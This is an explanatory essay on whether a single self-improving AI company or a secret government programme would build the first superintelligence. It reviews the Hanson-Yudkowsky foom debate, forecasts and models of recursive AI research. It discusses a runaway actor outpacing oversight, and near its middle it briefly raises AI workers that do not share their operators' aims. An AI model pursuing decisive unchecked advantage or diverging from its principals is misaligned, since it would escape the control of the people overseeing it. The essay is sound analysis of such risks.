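# Whether the first superintelligence would come from a self-improving company or a secret government programme

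## The claim and the premises it rests on

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them working together, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Most writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks, to come first, and many expect superintelligence to follow it quickly. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is that AI research is itself a cognitive task, so a company whose model outperformed its researchers would use the model to do that research. Training a model takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so the company could run a great many copies at once. Those copies would produce better models, which would be better still at the research. An intelligence explosion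 is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems in this way and progress keeps accelerating.

One forecast is that a single organisation will build superintelligence first and have it running before anyone else can react. In one version that organisation is a self-improving company, and in the other it is a secret government programme.

In the company version, a frontier developer, one of the few organisations that train the most capable AI models, builds superintelligence first. It uses its AI and private data to get better at building AI, the better AI improves it further, and its rivals never catch up. The economist Robin Hanson sketched an early example of such a company, an imagined firm called UberTool. In the agency version, an intelligence agency or another secret government programme already has technology that outsiders do not know about, and it builds superintelligence in secret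 before public developers do.

### Five premises

Either version is true only if all of the following hold:

1. One organisation builds the first superintelligence by itself.
2. The organisation's assets (its AI, its data, its hidden technology) speed up its own research, and the results speed it up again.
3. The resulting lead grows faster than it leaks to rivals through departing staff, theft, publication or copying.
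4. The work stays hidden until it is too late for rivals or governments to respond.
5. The organisation puts the system to use before anyone else has a comparable one.

Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, given the ones before it, would give the whole forecast about a 17% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and the premises support one another, since fast compounding leaves less time for a lead to leak. Still, a person can find every premise plausible and reasonably doubt the conclusion.

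The two versions rest on different premises. The company version depends on compounding, in which each research advance speeds up the next. A firm that achieved this might win while hiding little more than its newest internal models. The government version depends on secrecy, because hidden technology is the only reason to expect an agency to be ahead. If the agency started far enough ahead, it would need almost no compounding.

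*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay Brian Tomasik began around 2014, sets out the standard sketch of how AI progress could compound. Let I(t) be the intelligence of AI systems at time t. While humans of constant ability do the engineering, dI/dt = c, and I grows linearly. Once the systems do the engineering themselves, dI/dt = kI, and I grows exponentially. Tomasik doubts the second equation because the problems may get harder as the systems get better. He also points out that any rich and technically capable group not too far behind could speed up its own work in the same way.

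That last point matters for premise 3. Suppose two developers follow the same exponential curve, one a year behind the other, and ability doubles every year. Over five years the leader goes from 2 units to 64 and the follower from 1 to 32. The capability gap, the difference between them at one moment, grows from 1 unit to 32. The calendar lead, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, is still one year. The calendar lead grows only if the leader's ability compounds faster than its rivals'.

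The claims that a project will be first, secret and alone are also separate, though people often treat them as one. In September 2024 OpenAI was first with a reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the model and sold access to it, so it was not secret. OpenAI was also not alone for long. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had R1, which could compete with OpenAI's reasoning models and allegedly cost less than $6 million to train. According to Quartz, R1 briefly matched the American models in February 2025. A correct forecast that OpenAI would be first would therefore have been a poor guide to who had reasoning models six months later.

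### What goes into a frontier model, and who makes them

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the amount used in notable frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower growth factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and adds that almost all of this computing power comes through a single chip foundry in Taiwan. Data is the material a model learns from. The kind of data that matters most to the company version of the claim is proprietary data, which one organisation holds and its rivals cannot obtain.

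Algorithms are the methods used in training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year, and that techniques applied after the main training run are worth perhaps another factor of three. Skilled people find these methods and decide which experiments deserve the compute, and they can change employers. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, would let a developer replace some of these people and improve the algorithms faster, but it would not by itself produce more chips.

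Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in December 2026, but their order depends on the test. The 17 November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 hard tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research, and put Astra ahead of Fable, with Google well behind both. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared an earlier pair of models and found OpenAI's slightly ahead overall but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead at software engineering. These rankings cover released models, but a company's internal deployment, its use of models for its own work, can include models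 that outsiders have never tested.

### The rival answers

Several developers might reach superintelligence at nearly the same time, as happened with reasoning models, so that none gets to act alone. It might instead emerge gradually across the economy, as thousands of firms build and use slightly better AI each month, with no single system that counts as the first superintelligence. An open community might build it from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Or a small unknown team might find an idea that the large developers missed.

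Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 27 October that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model in its index had widened, and that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places.

An older answer in this debate is that a small team would get there first. The forum post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the belief that such a team could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. Another early post, *I know when the Singularity will occur*, argues that big spenders are more likely to succeed. Large investments put people on the moon and sequenced the human genome. A very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and sequenced the genome alone, but nobody did. The post also hints at the company version, remarking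 that an attempt to dominate web search should look much like an attempt to win the race to superhuman AI. More recent evidence also favours money and scale. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six new, heavily funded laboratories and expects three of them not to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. The small-team answer keeps most of the five premises, though, because it changes who wins but still assumes a single winner.

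### Tomasik's guess, and what happened

When Tomasik wrote the section of his essay headed "Who will first develop human-level AI?", the leaders in AI and robotics seemed to him to be mostly in academia, with some in big corporations and in startups, a number of which Google had bought. He also listed government candidates. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded academic work and ran prize competitions. The CIA and the NSA had some interest in AI for data mining, and the NSA had built computing clusters that cost billions of dollars.

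He doubted that companies would have a reason to develop highly autonomous AI, since the basic research might take too long to pay off. He thought academia or government was better suited to it, though Google was "not a normal company" and might lead. He also thought that if people began to panic, governments might suspend public academic work and take over completely. Even then, he expected a secret Manhattan Project-style effort to add abilities in small steps rather than a sudden jump, because it would face the same limits on computing power as everyone else.

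Opinion had begun to shift by December 2017, when four experts gave Axios their views in *The war to create the singularity* (2017). Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar named China as the likely winner. Ian Bremmer, founder of the political consultancy Eurasia Group, named the United States and expected private companies to do the work.

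Companies did come to dominate AI development. Stanford HAI attributes more than 90% of notable AI models to industry and says the frontier is increasingly concentrated in a few organisations, which disclose less and less about how they train their systems. Tomasik's technical reason for patience also no longer holds. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, was the existing method closest to AGI, and he was reassured that companies used it so little. Kan and colleagues now attribute the awkward manner of OpenAI's newest models partly to the company's very heavy use of reinforcement learning.

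The argument about slow payoffs failed because many of the intermediate steps towards general AI were commercially useful, so companies could sell each one without waiting for the last. Tomasik says elsewhere in the essay that these steps would be useful, but he concludes that the technology would spread widely as it was sold. Whether it will spread that way remains open, and this is a large part of the difference between the company version and gradual emergence.

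### Current forecasts of who will be first

Forecasters now heavily favour a company. Metaculus, a platform that pools volunteers' predictions, has a set of questions about what kind of research group will develop the first AGI. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), which opened on 5 November 2021, concerns whether the group will be part of a government project. MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* concerns a university instead. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), open since 7 August 2025, covers individual companies, as does *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* on Manifold, a site where traders bet play money. Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* concerns firms that mainly sell access to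 a model for use in customers' software.

| Question | Source | Answer | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI group part of a for-profit corporation? | Metaculus | 87% | mid-2026 |
| First AGI group part of a government project? | Metaculus | 11% | mid-2026 |
| First AGI group part of a university? | MaxR | 4% | October 2024 |
| Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence? | Metaculus | Alphabet (Google) 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2%, Anthropic 18.2% | late 2025 |
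| Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI? | Manifold | OpenAI 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12%, a government 9% | 2025 |
| AGI from a company that mainly sells model access? | Manifold | 67% | 2026 |

The split between companies and governments has been steady, with the government question at 10% in 2024. The odds on particular companies deserve less weight because they predate the releases of autumn 2026 and, on Metaculus, come from only about 60 people.

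All of these questions also concern AGI. Metaculus forecasters' median estimate of the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence is 28 months, with a range from about 8 months to nearly 10 years, and the leader could change in that time. The time could also be short. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. On that schedule, rivals have much less time to overtake today's leaders.

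Secrecy is harder for prediction markets to capture. Manifold's question resolves to whoever first *reveals* human-level AGI in public, so an agency that built it and kept quiet would not count, and the 9% for governments does not estimate the chance that a secret programme gets there first. The closest published estimate of concealment comes from another Metaculus question, which asks how long the first AGI will have been online before the public learns of it. In October 2025 the median was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, with a range from 11 days to nearly 8 months.

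Some well-known scenarios give governments a much larger role. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a close partnership by 2027 between the US government and the leading American developer, with the government controlling the developer's key decisions. The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of a government-led project is *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which came from a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants considered the first AI system to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster, assuming it appears in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government both decided when training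 started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

The participants' average answer was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave higher answers (40%) than the forecasters (28%). The answer depends heavily on which precedents apply. In the historical data the participants saw, the US government had led 78% of megaprojects and 23% of AI developments.

They also gave an average 46% chance that, if there was such a project, the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a project gives about 16% for one under military or intelligence control. That is probably too high for the agency version, since the definition doesn't require secrecy or technology that companies lack. Most of the 34% comes from arrangements such as a government-led consortium of laboratories (14%) or a single private contractor (9%). The arrangement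 closest to the agency version, a government laboratory that builds the system itself, accounts for 4%.

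## A company that improves its own tools

The company version of the forecast depends on a self-improving organisation, one whose products make it better at developing their next versions. Many ordinary projects do this to a small degree. For example, the programmers who maintain Eclipse, a widely used code editor, use Eclipse to write it. But the forecast requires a firm whose tools improve one another so quickly that it outpaces everyone else. In November 2008 Hanson asked what it would take to believe in such a firm. His posts and the long argument with Yudkowsky that followed make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

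### UberTool's business plan

In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form loops, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If a loop is short and its links are strong, all the tools in it can improve together very fast. Such bursts usually end quickly, and Hanson counts at most three in human history that were large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

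He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reading a business plan from UberTool Corp. The company has found a promising set of tools that aid one another, and it plans to spend millions on pushing them through such a burst. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and concentrate on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. It intends to stay closed until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of a prize that size might justify an investment, so Hanson asks what would convince the investor that the company had that chance.

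Yudkowsky replied that the tools would have to be an invention on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set the standard too low. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in the plan would not. A commenter on *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* turned the company down because it puts far too much into productivity and too little into growth, and is too small to do the research it needs.

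### Engelbart's team

Hanson thought one real team had come close to trying the plan. In a 1962 paper, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. He wanted a whole way of working that combined human hunches and trial and error with better concepts, notation, methods and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen 2015).

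Engelbart set up a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute, funded mostly by the agency now called DARPA. His plan, which he called bootstrapping, was close to Hanson's loop. The team would build computer tools, use them for its own daily work, and so become better at building the next set. In December 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, including a mouse, hypertext, windows on a screen, video conferencing and several people editing the same document. At the time, most people submitted jobs to a computer in batches and waited.

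The team did not go on to displace anyone. Its funding shrank in the early 1970s, as Congress restricted what the military could pay for and the Apollo programme ended. Several researchers left for Xerox's new research centre, partly because they believed in personal computers rather than the large shared ones Engelbart favoured. In the late 1970s the institute sold what remained to Tymshare, which offered the system as office software. Engelbart later recalled that the institute had licensed the mouse to Apple for about $40,000.

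Hanson does not think Engelbart missed some crucial idea, and doubts that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools. A closed team has to find them all by itself. Engelbart's tools did not seem to make his own people radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson could think of small teams that had suddenly gained great power, but none that had done so the way UberTool would.

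Engelbart's team is an imperfect test of the idea. It showed its work publicly, whereas UberTool would have kept its work secret, and it lost its funding partly for reasons unrelated to how well its tools worked. But it used those tools every day for years, with skilled staff and a leader who understood early what computers would be good for. If such loops were easy to start, the team should have shown some sign of acceleration before its funding ran out.

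### Why an AI might do better than a mouse

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as UberTool, but for a different reason. He argued that most of the work of writing and inventing happens in a person's head, where a word processor cannot help. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing came from using a typewriter, a tool he expected to make people 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive, and they would be no better at designing computers than before.

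The team also produced only a tiny share of the technology it used. If a group creates 1% of the progress it depends on, making its own research 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. The other 99% still comes from outside at the same rate, and everyone else gets it too. By this arithmetic, a company must do a large part of the relevant research itself before improving its own tools speeds up its progress much.

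Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the engineers at the chipmaker Intel. At the time, chip performance doubled about every eighteen months. He guessed that giving the engineers desktop computers from ten years in the future or the past would change that figure by only a month or so. But if the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, chips twice as fast would make them think twice as fast, and the next doubling would take nine months. He used the term recursivity for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. Unlike Engelbart's tools, which had little recursivity, an AI that does AI research has a great deal, because each better model is also a better researcher.

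Hanson saw no reason why AIs should gain more from past success than teams of people with tools do. He noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky about how much chip designers rely on the latest chips. More broadly, Hanson argued that dozens of factors in an economy constantly speed one another up, and the combined result is nearly always steady exponential growth. He said that growth can be made to look explosive by picking two of these factors and leaving out diminishing returns.

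The evidence since then has moved towards Yudkowsky, at least on whether the loop exists. In *Foom Update*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the leading AI systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", which was fair then but is no longer true. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that by May 2026 AI had automated a major component of AI research and development, and that people were increasingly using it to write the tests and check the code as well. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the claim, but he is also well placed to know. This sort of work is a large part of what Engelbart's tools left for people to do.

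The strength of the loop is much less certain. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, a workshop on automated AI research found that such research could give whoever does it a rapidly compounding advantage. The workshop also found a lot of disagreement about how fast the research might advance, and called for better ways to measure it.

### What separates the winner from the rest

A strong loop is not enough to support the forecast if several companies have one. Hanson asked what determines how far the best will be ahead of the second best when several firms race to make the next generation of any product, such as a lawnmower. He listed fifteen factors, and Yudkowsky added several more. The seven in this table matter most for AI developers.

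| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the winner's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Competitors differ in money, staff or equipment | Widens it |
| Cumulative advantage | Winning one round helps a firm win the next | Widens it |
| Recursivity (Yudkowsky's addition) | A firm's output quickly becomes an input to its next round | Widens it |
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones | Widens it |
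| Information leaks | Competitors find out what the best firm does and copy it | Narrows it |
| Shared standards | Competitors build in similar ways, so they can use what leaks | Narrows it |
| Interdependence | Firms need inputs from each other, so suppliers share the winner's gains | Narrows it |

Hanson used the list to explain why pioneers' advantages had shrunk over history. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry also transformed the world, but the gap between their pioneers and everyone else was much smaller. He attributed the smaller gap mainly to information leaking much more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards.

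The three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have far more resources than nearly all other developers. FutureSearch's pessimistic forecast for heavily funded new laboratories suggests that this gap is hard to close. The forecast does not cover the gaps among the three leaders, which determine whether one company wins alone.

Cumulative advantage is also strong. A good model attracts customers, and their money buys compute for the next model. Frontier developers grow by selling their tools, which answers the commenter's complaint that UberTool neglected growth. But selling a tool also shares its benefits. Yudkowsky observed that a company with a productivity tool can give its own people a 10% boost, or sell the tool and give lots of people a 10% boost. Frontier developers do both, so they keep to themselves only the advantage that their unreleased models add.

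Clark's workshop found that frontier AI companies in general are using AI to speed up their research, and that they use it more as the models improve. This should widen their lead over companies without frontier models. For one frontier company to pull ahead of the others in this way, AI would have to speed up its research noticeably more than theirs, for example because it reached some threshold of automation well before they did.

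Much of Hanson's argument has always depended on lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his claim that a runaway leader would require "a quite unusual lumpiness relative to the history we've seen for innovation". Reasoning models are a good recent candidate for a large advance, but OpenAI's lead in them lasted only months. The compute needed for a given level of performance has also fallen fairly steadily, which looks more like many small improvements than a few decisive ones. This is weak evidence about the future, since one very large idea would break the pattern without warning.

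DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 shows that a follower can obtain a leader's idea or find it independently. Shared standards make this easier, because a trick that works for one company will probably work for another that builds models in much the same way. Hanson observed in a 2022 post that the strongest systems all used relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms, with enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets. Developers now disclose less about their training, so outsiders can't tell how similar the designs still are.

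Frontier developers look least like UberTool in their dependence on other companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that Engelbart would have had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from the power company, and couldn't have improved either. A frontier developer has the same problem on a larger scale, because its chips come from the same Taiwanese foundry as nearly everyone else's. A company whose AI doubled the productivity of its researchers would still have to wait for chips, and the foundry could sell equally good ones to its rivals.

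The widening factors mostly separate a small group of leaders from everyone else, while the narrowing ones keep those leaders close together. That fits the close race among today's three leaders. Hanson similarly wrote in 2022 that the very best systems were not much better than the second and third best. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argued that it is rare for advances to be very lumpy, for a technology to improve abilities broadly, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. AI already seems to improve abilities broadly, so the runaway case now depends mainly on the other two.

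### Why firms stop growing

UberTool also planned to enter most industries, which a company of humans would struggle to manage even with the best tools. The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work on the open market. A firm grows until arranging work internally costs just as much. In many industries, bigger firms have lower costs per unit because they spread fixed costs over more output, but something still limits their growth.

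Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to talk or come into conflict, and a thousand form almost half a million. Dai thinks the largest part of this cost comes from people wanting different things. An employee wants a promotion or an easy week, and the owner wants profit, so the firm has to pay for supervisors, audits and incentives. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Divisions of the same firm also hide information from one another when honesty would reduce their budgets.

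Dai then imagined a company whose workers were all AGIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted. They could ask each other for the truth, and nearly all the costs that come from conflicting interests would disappear, so the company could grow far larger than any today. Considering only efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run a whole economy. He thought some governments would notice this and put all their country's productive resources under one AGI, so the argument could favour a state as easily as a company.

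A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made many of the same points in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom added that an AI system made of perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire away or bribe. Engelbart lost several researchers to Xerox. A laboratory staffed by copies of its own model would not lose anyone that way, although outsiders could still steal the model.

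Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the same thread. In his experience of large companies, conflicting aims had caused less trouble than plans too large and complex for him to understand easily. He also argued that workers with identical aims would still have to tell each other what they know. Dai answered that the company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and coordinate them only where that was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests are the bigger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had told him that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

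Shah's other objection was that legal institutions already stop companies from gaining too much power, and he saw no strong reason to expect that to change. Dai thought countries that allowed giant AI-run firms would outgrow those that did not, which would put the laws under pressure. This may be right over decades, but such pressure would be little help to a company that wants to get far ahead of its rivals in a year or two.

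### Copying the best people

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described in more detail how such a firm would work. Hiring and training talented people is slow and expensive for companies today. An AI firm could train one excellent engineer, then make as many copies as it had computers to run, each with all the original's skills and tacit knowledge. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. A fully automated Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive, so that one mind reviewed every product and every piece of code. The central AI could then absorb what all the copies had learned.

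A company made of software could also evolve, because it could reliably reproduce its own culture. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who wondered why the best corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy, so a successful company cannot reliably reproduce its culture even from one decade to the next.

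Patel still does not think that one giant firm must result. Internal planning can beat the market for a while, but a firm needs profits and losses as an outside measure of whether its plans are good. If a firm grew too large, its plans might no longer match reality. He also expects conflict between managers and shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the business while shareholders would know about as little as they do now. He gave his whole picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

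One reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected that it ignored the cost of compute. He estimated that all the AI computing clusters in the United States could at that time run a workforce in the low to middle tens of millions. He argued that a firm with a fixed budget for a project could spend it all on one agent or split it between two. Two would finish sooner, but some of the money would go on messages between them. Since one agent already works fast and around the clock, the firm would often choose to use just one. Another reader replied that the cost of coordination would be negligible and that there would eventually be enough compute for billions of AIs.

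The compute objection seems sound as a limit on how soon one firm could run the whole economy, but it matters much less for AI research, because a frontier developer employs only a few thousand people. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, forecast that each laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Even hundreds of thousands is a small fraction of the tens of millions that the reader thought possible. A company could therefore multiply its research staff long before it could staff most industries, and the forecast depends on research staff growing first.

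All of these arguments assume that the AI workers share the aims of whoever runs the company. If they didn't, the company would have a new version of the principal-agent problem, possibly a worse one, since every copy of an AI would have the same fault.

### Corporations have not run away

A long-standing objection is that large companies have worked to increase their own intelligence for generations, and none has gained control of the world by doing so. Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are intelligent agents, artificial creatures that share the planet with people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* concludes that many organisations have more than human intelligence and actively work to increase it, for example by hiring analysts and buying better software.

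AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come close only to the collective kind, since they can do any task that divides into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. They work no faster than their staff, and their ideas are no better. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed.

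Games show the same limit. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, considers a Microsoft-sized company trying to play Go in 2010. The company could have picked its strongest player, but it would not have played far above that person's level, so it would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov also won his chess game against "The World".

Arbital also explains why companies improve themselves so little. A company's intelligence comes almost entirely from its employees, and the company cannot change how their brains work. New procedures meant to improve its thinking often just add bureaucracy. An AI developer's business is making better models, so it can change how its AI workers think. It can also run them at faster than human speed. The history of corporations is therefore poor evidence that an AI developer could not improve itself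 quickly.

There is also a precedent for a collective intelligence leaving its competitors behind. *AGIs as collectives* points out that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees. Millions of humans did it together, by accumulating knowledge through culture, although the chimpanzees could not copy what humans learned. The essay predicts strong incentives to run many copies of an AGI and let them share knowledge as humans do.

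The history of corporations is more informative about their surroundings. Every large company has had to deal with governments, suppliers and other companies of its own size, whose people think as fast as its own staff. A self-improving AI company would have to deal with them too, and some of its rivals would have AI of their own. Arbital replies that faster thinking could turn a small lead into a large one. If a developer two months ahead of its nearest rival had AI researchers that worked fifty times as fast as people, it would fit more than eight years of thinking into those two months. Its gain would depend on how much of its research was thinking rather than waiting for chips and for experiments to finish.

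## Whether AI research done by AI compounds

A developer could have thousands of AI researchers working at many times human speed. Its progress would not speed up by the same factor, because research also involves waiting for experiments, and because ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress compounds only if each better model adds enough research effort to more than offset both effects. Economists have a simple equation for how ideas get harder to find, and a small addition to it accounts for the wait for experiments.

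### The loop as an equation

Let A be the efficiency of a developer's software, meaning how much performance it gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, A doubles. Let R be research effort, the amount of labour that goes into improving the software. The equation gives the proportional growth rate of A, up to a constant:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

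The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to adding researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, once a team has doubled A, the percentage growth rate of A halves unless the team grows.

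While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it, R depends on A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually ask whether the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The table sets β = 1 and assumes the first doubling of A takes a year.

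| r | Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Raises it by about 15% | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | None | 10 years |
| 0.8 | Lowers it by about 13% | 20 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, so even a modest difference in r matters a lot over time.

Compounding matters less at the start. If a company replaces its human researchers with AI and its research effort jumps 32-fold, the growth rate immediately rises 16-fold at λ = 0.8. With r = 0.8, the rate then falls by 13% with each doubling, but A would have to double twenty times before progress fell back to its old pace. Ten doublings that would have taken 20 years would take about 15 months. A company could therefore have a very large burst of progress without compounding, if the jump in effort were big enough and nothing else held the research up.

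Tomasik's equation for AI systems that do their own engineering, dI/dt = kI, is the case where r is exactly 1. The proportional growth rate stays at k forever, which happens only if the extra effort from smarter systems exactly cancels the extra difficulty of the problems. His main objection is that the problems may get harder faster than this, which would put r below 1. He also objected that any project would face limits on computing power, which the equation leaves out.

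### What r might be

Researchers usually estimate r from historical data. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily for years, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold a year. r would be about 1.6 if research effort doubled every year over the same period, and about 0.8 if it quadrupled every year.

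So the answer depends on how to measure research effort, and no measure is obviously correct. The options include the number of researchers, their salaries, and the compute they use for experiments. Compute for notable frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If experimental compute grew at that rate and was the only input that mattered, r would be about 0.7.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied several statistical methods to older kinds of software. They estimated an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Their central estimates for some other fields, such as computer vision, were above 1, with wide margins of error.

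For AI research itself, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With β = 1, each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by about a third at the bottom of that range and multiply it by six at the top. They combined this range with guesses about the initial jump in research effort and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. Their model gave about a 60% chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

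These estimates come mostly from research by humans, so they may not apply to research by AI. Better software would make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, and R would then grow faster than A. But r should fall as software approaches whatever limits exist. It seems reasonable to treat r as about equally likely to be above or below 1, and to distrust any forecast that needs it to be much higher than 1.

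### When experiments need chips

AI researchers test most ideas by training two models, one with a single change to the method and one without it, and comparing them. Each test uses compute, and a company cannot get more chips by running more copies of its AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

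How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. Taxi drivers and taxis have an elasticity near zero, because a firm with ten cars gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift. If σ is 1 or more, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help only up to a limit.

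The standard formula combines research labour L and experimental compute K, here with equal weight:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The table holds compute fixed and shows how much total research effort rises when the company adds only researchers.

| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times |
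| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a company with a million AI researchers would do at most twice as much research as before. Its software would improve faster for a while, and then progress would slow as ideas got harder to find. At 0.8, the limit is high enough to allow the kind of burst described above.

The last row uses an empirical estimate from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which collected data on staff, wages and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model the elasticity was about 2.58, so compute and researchers could easily replace each other. A second model measured compute by the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. There the elasticity was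 roughly zero, so compute and researchers could barely replace each other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The dataset is also small, covering only four companies over ten years.

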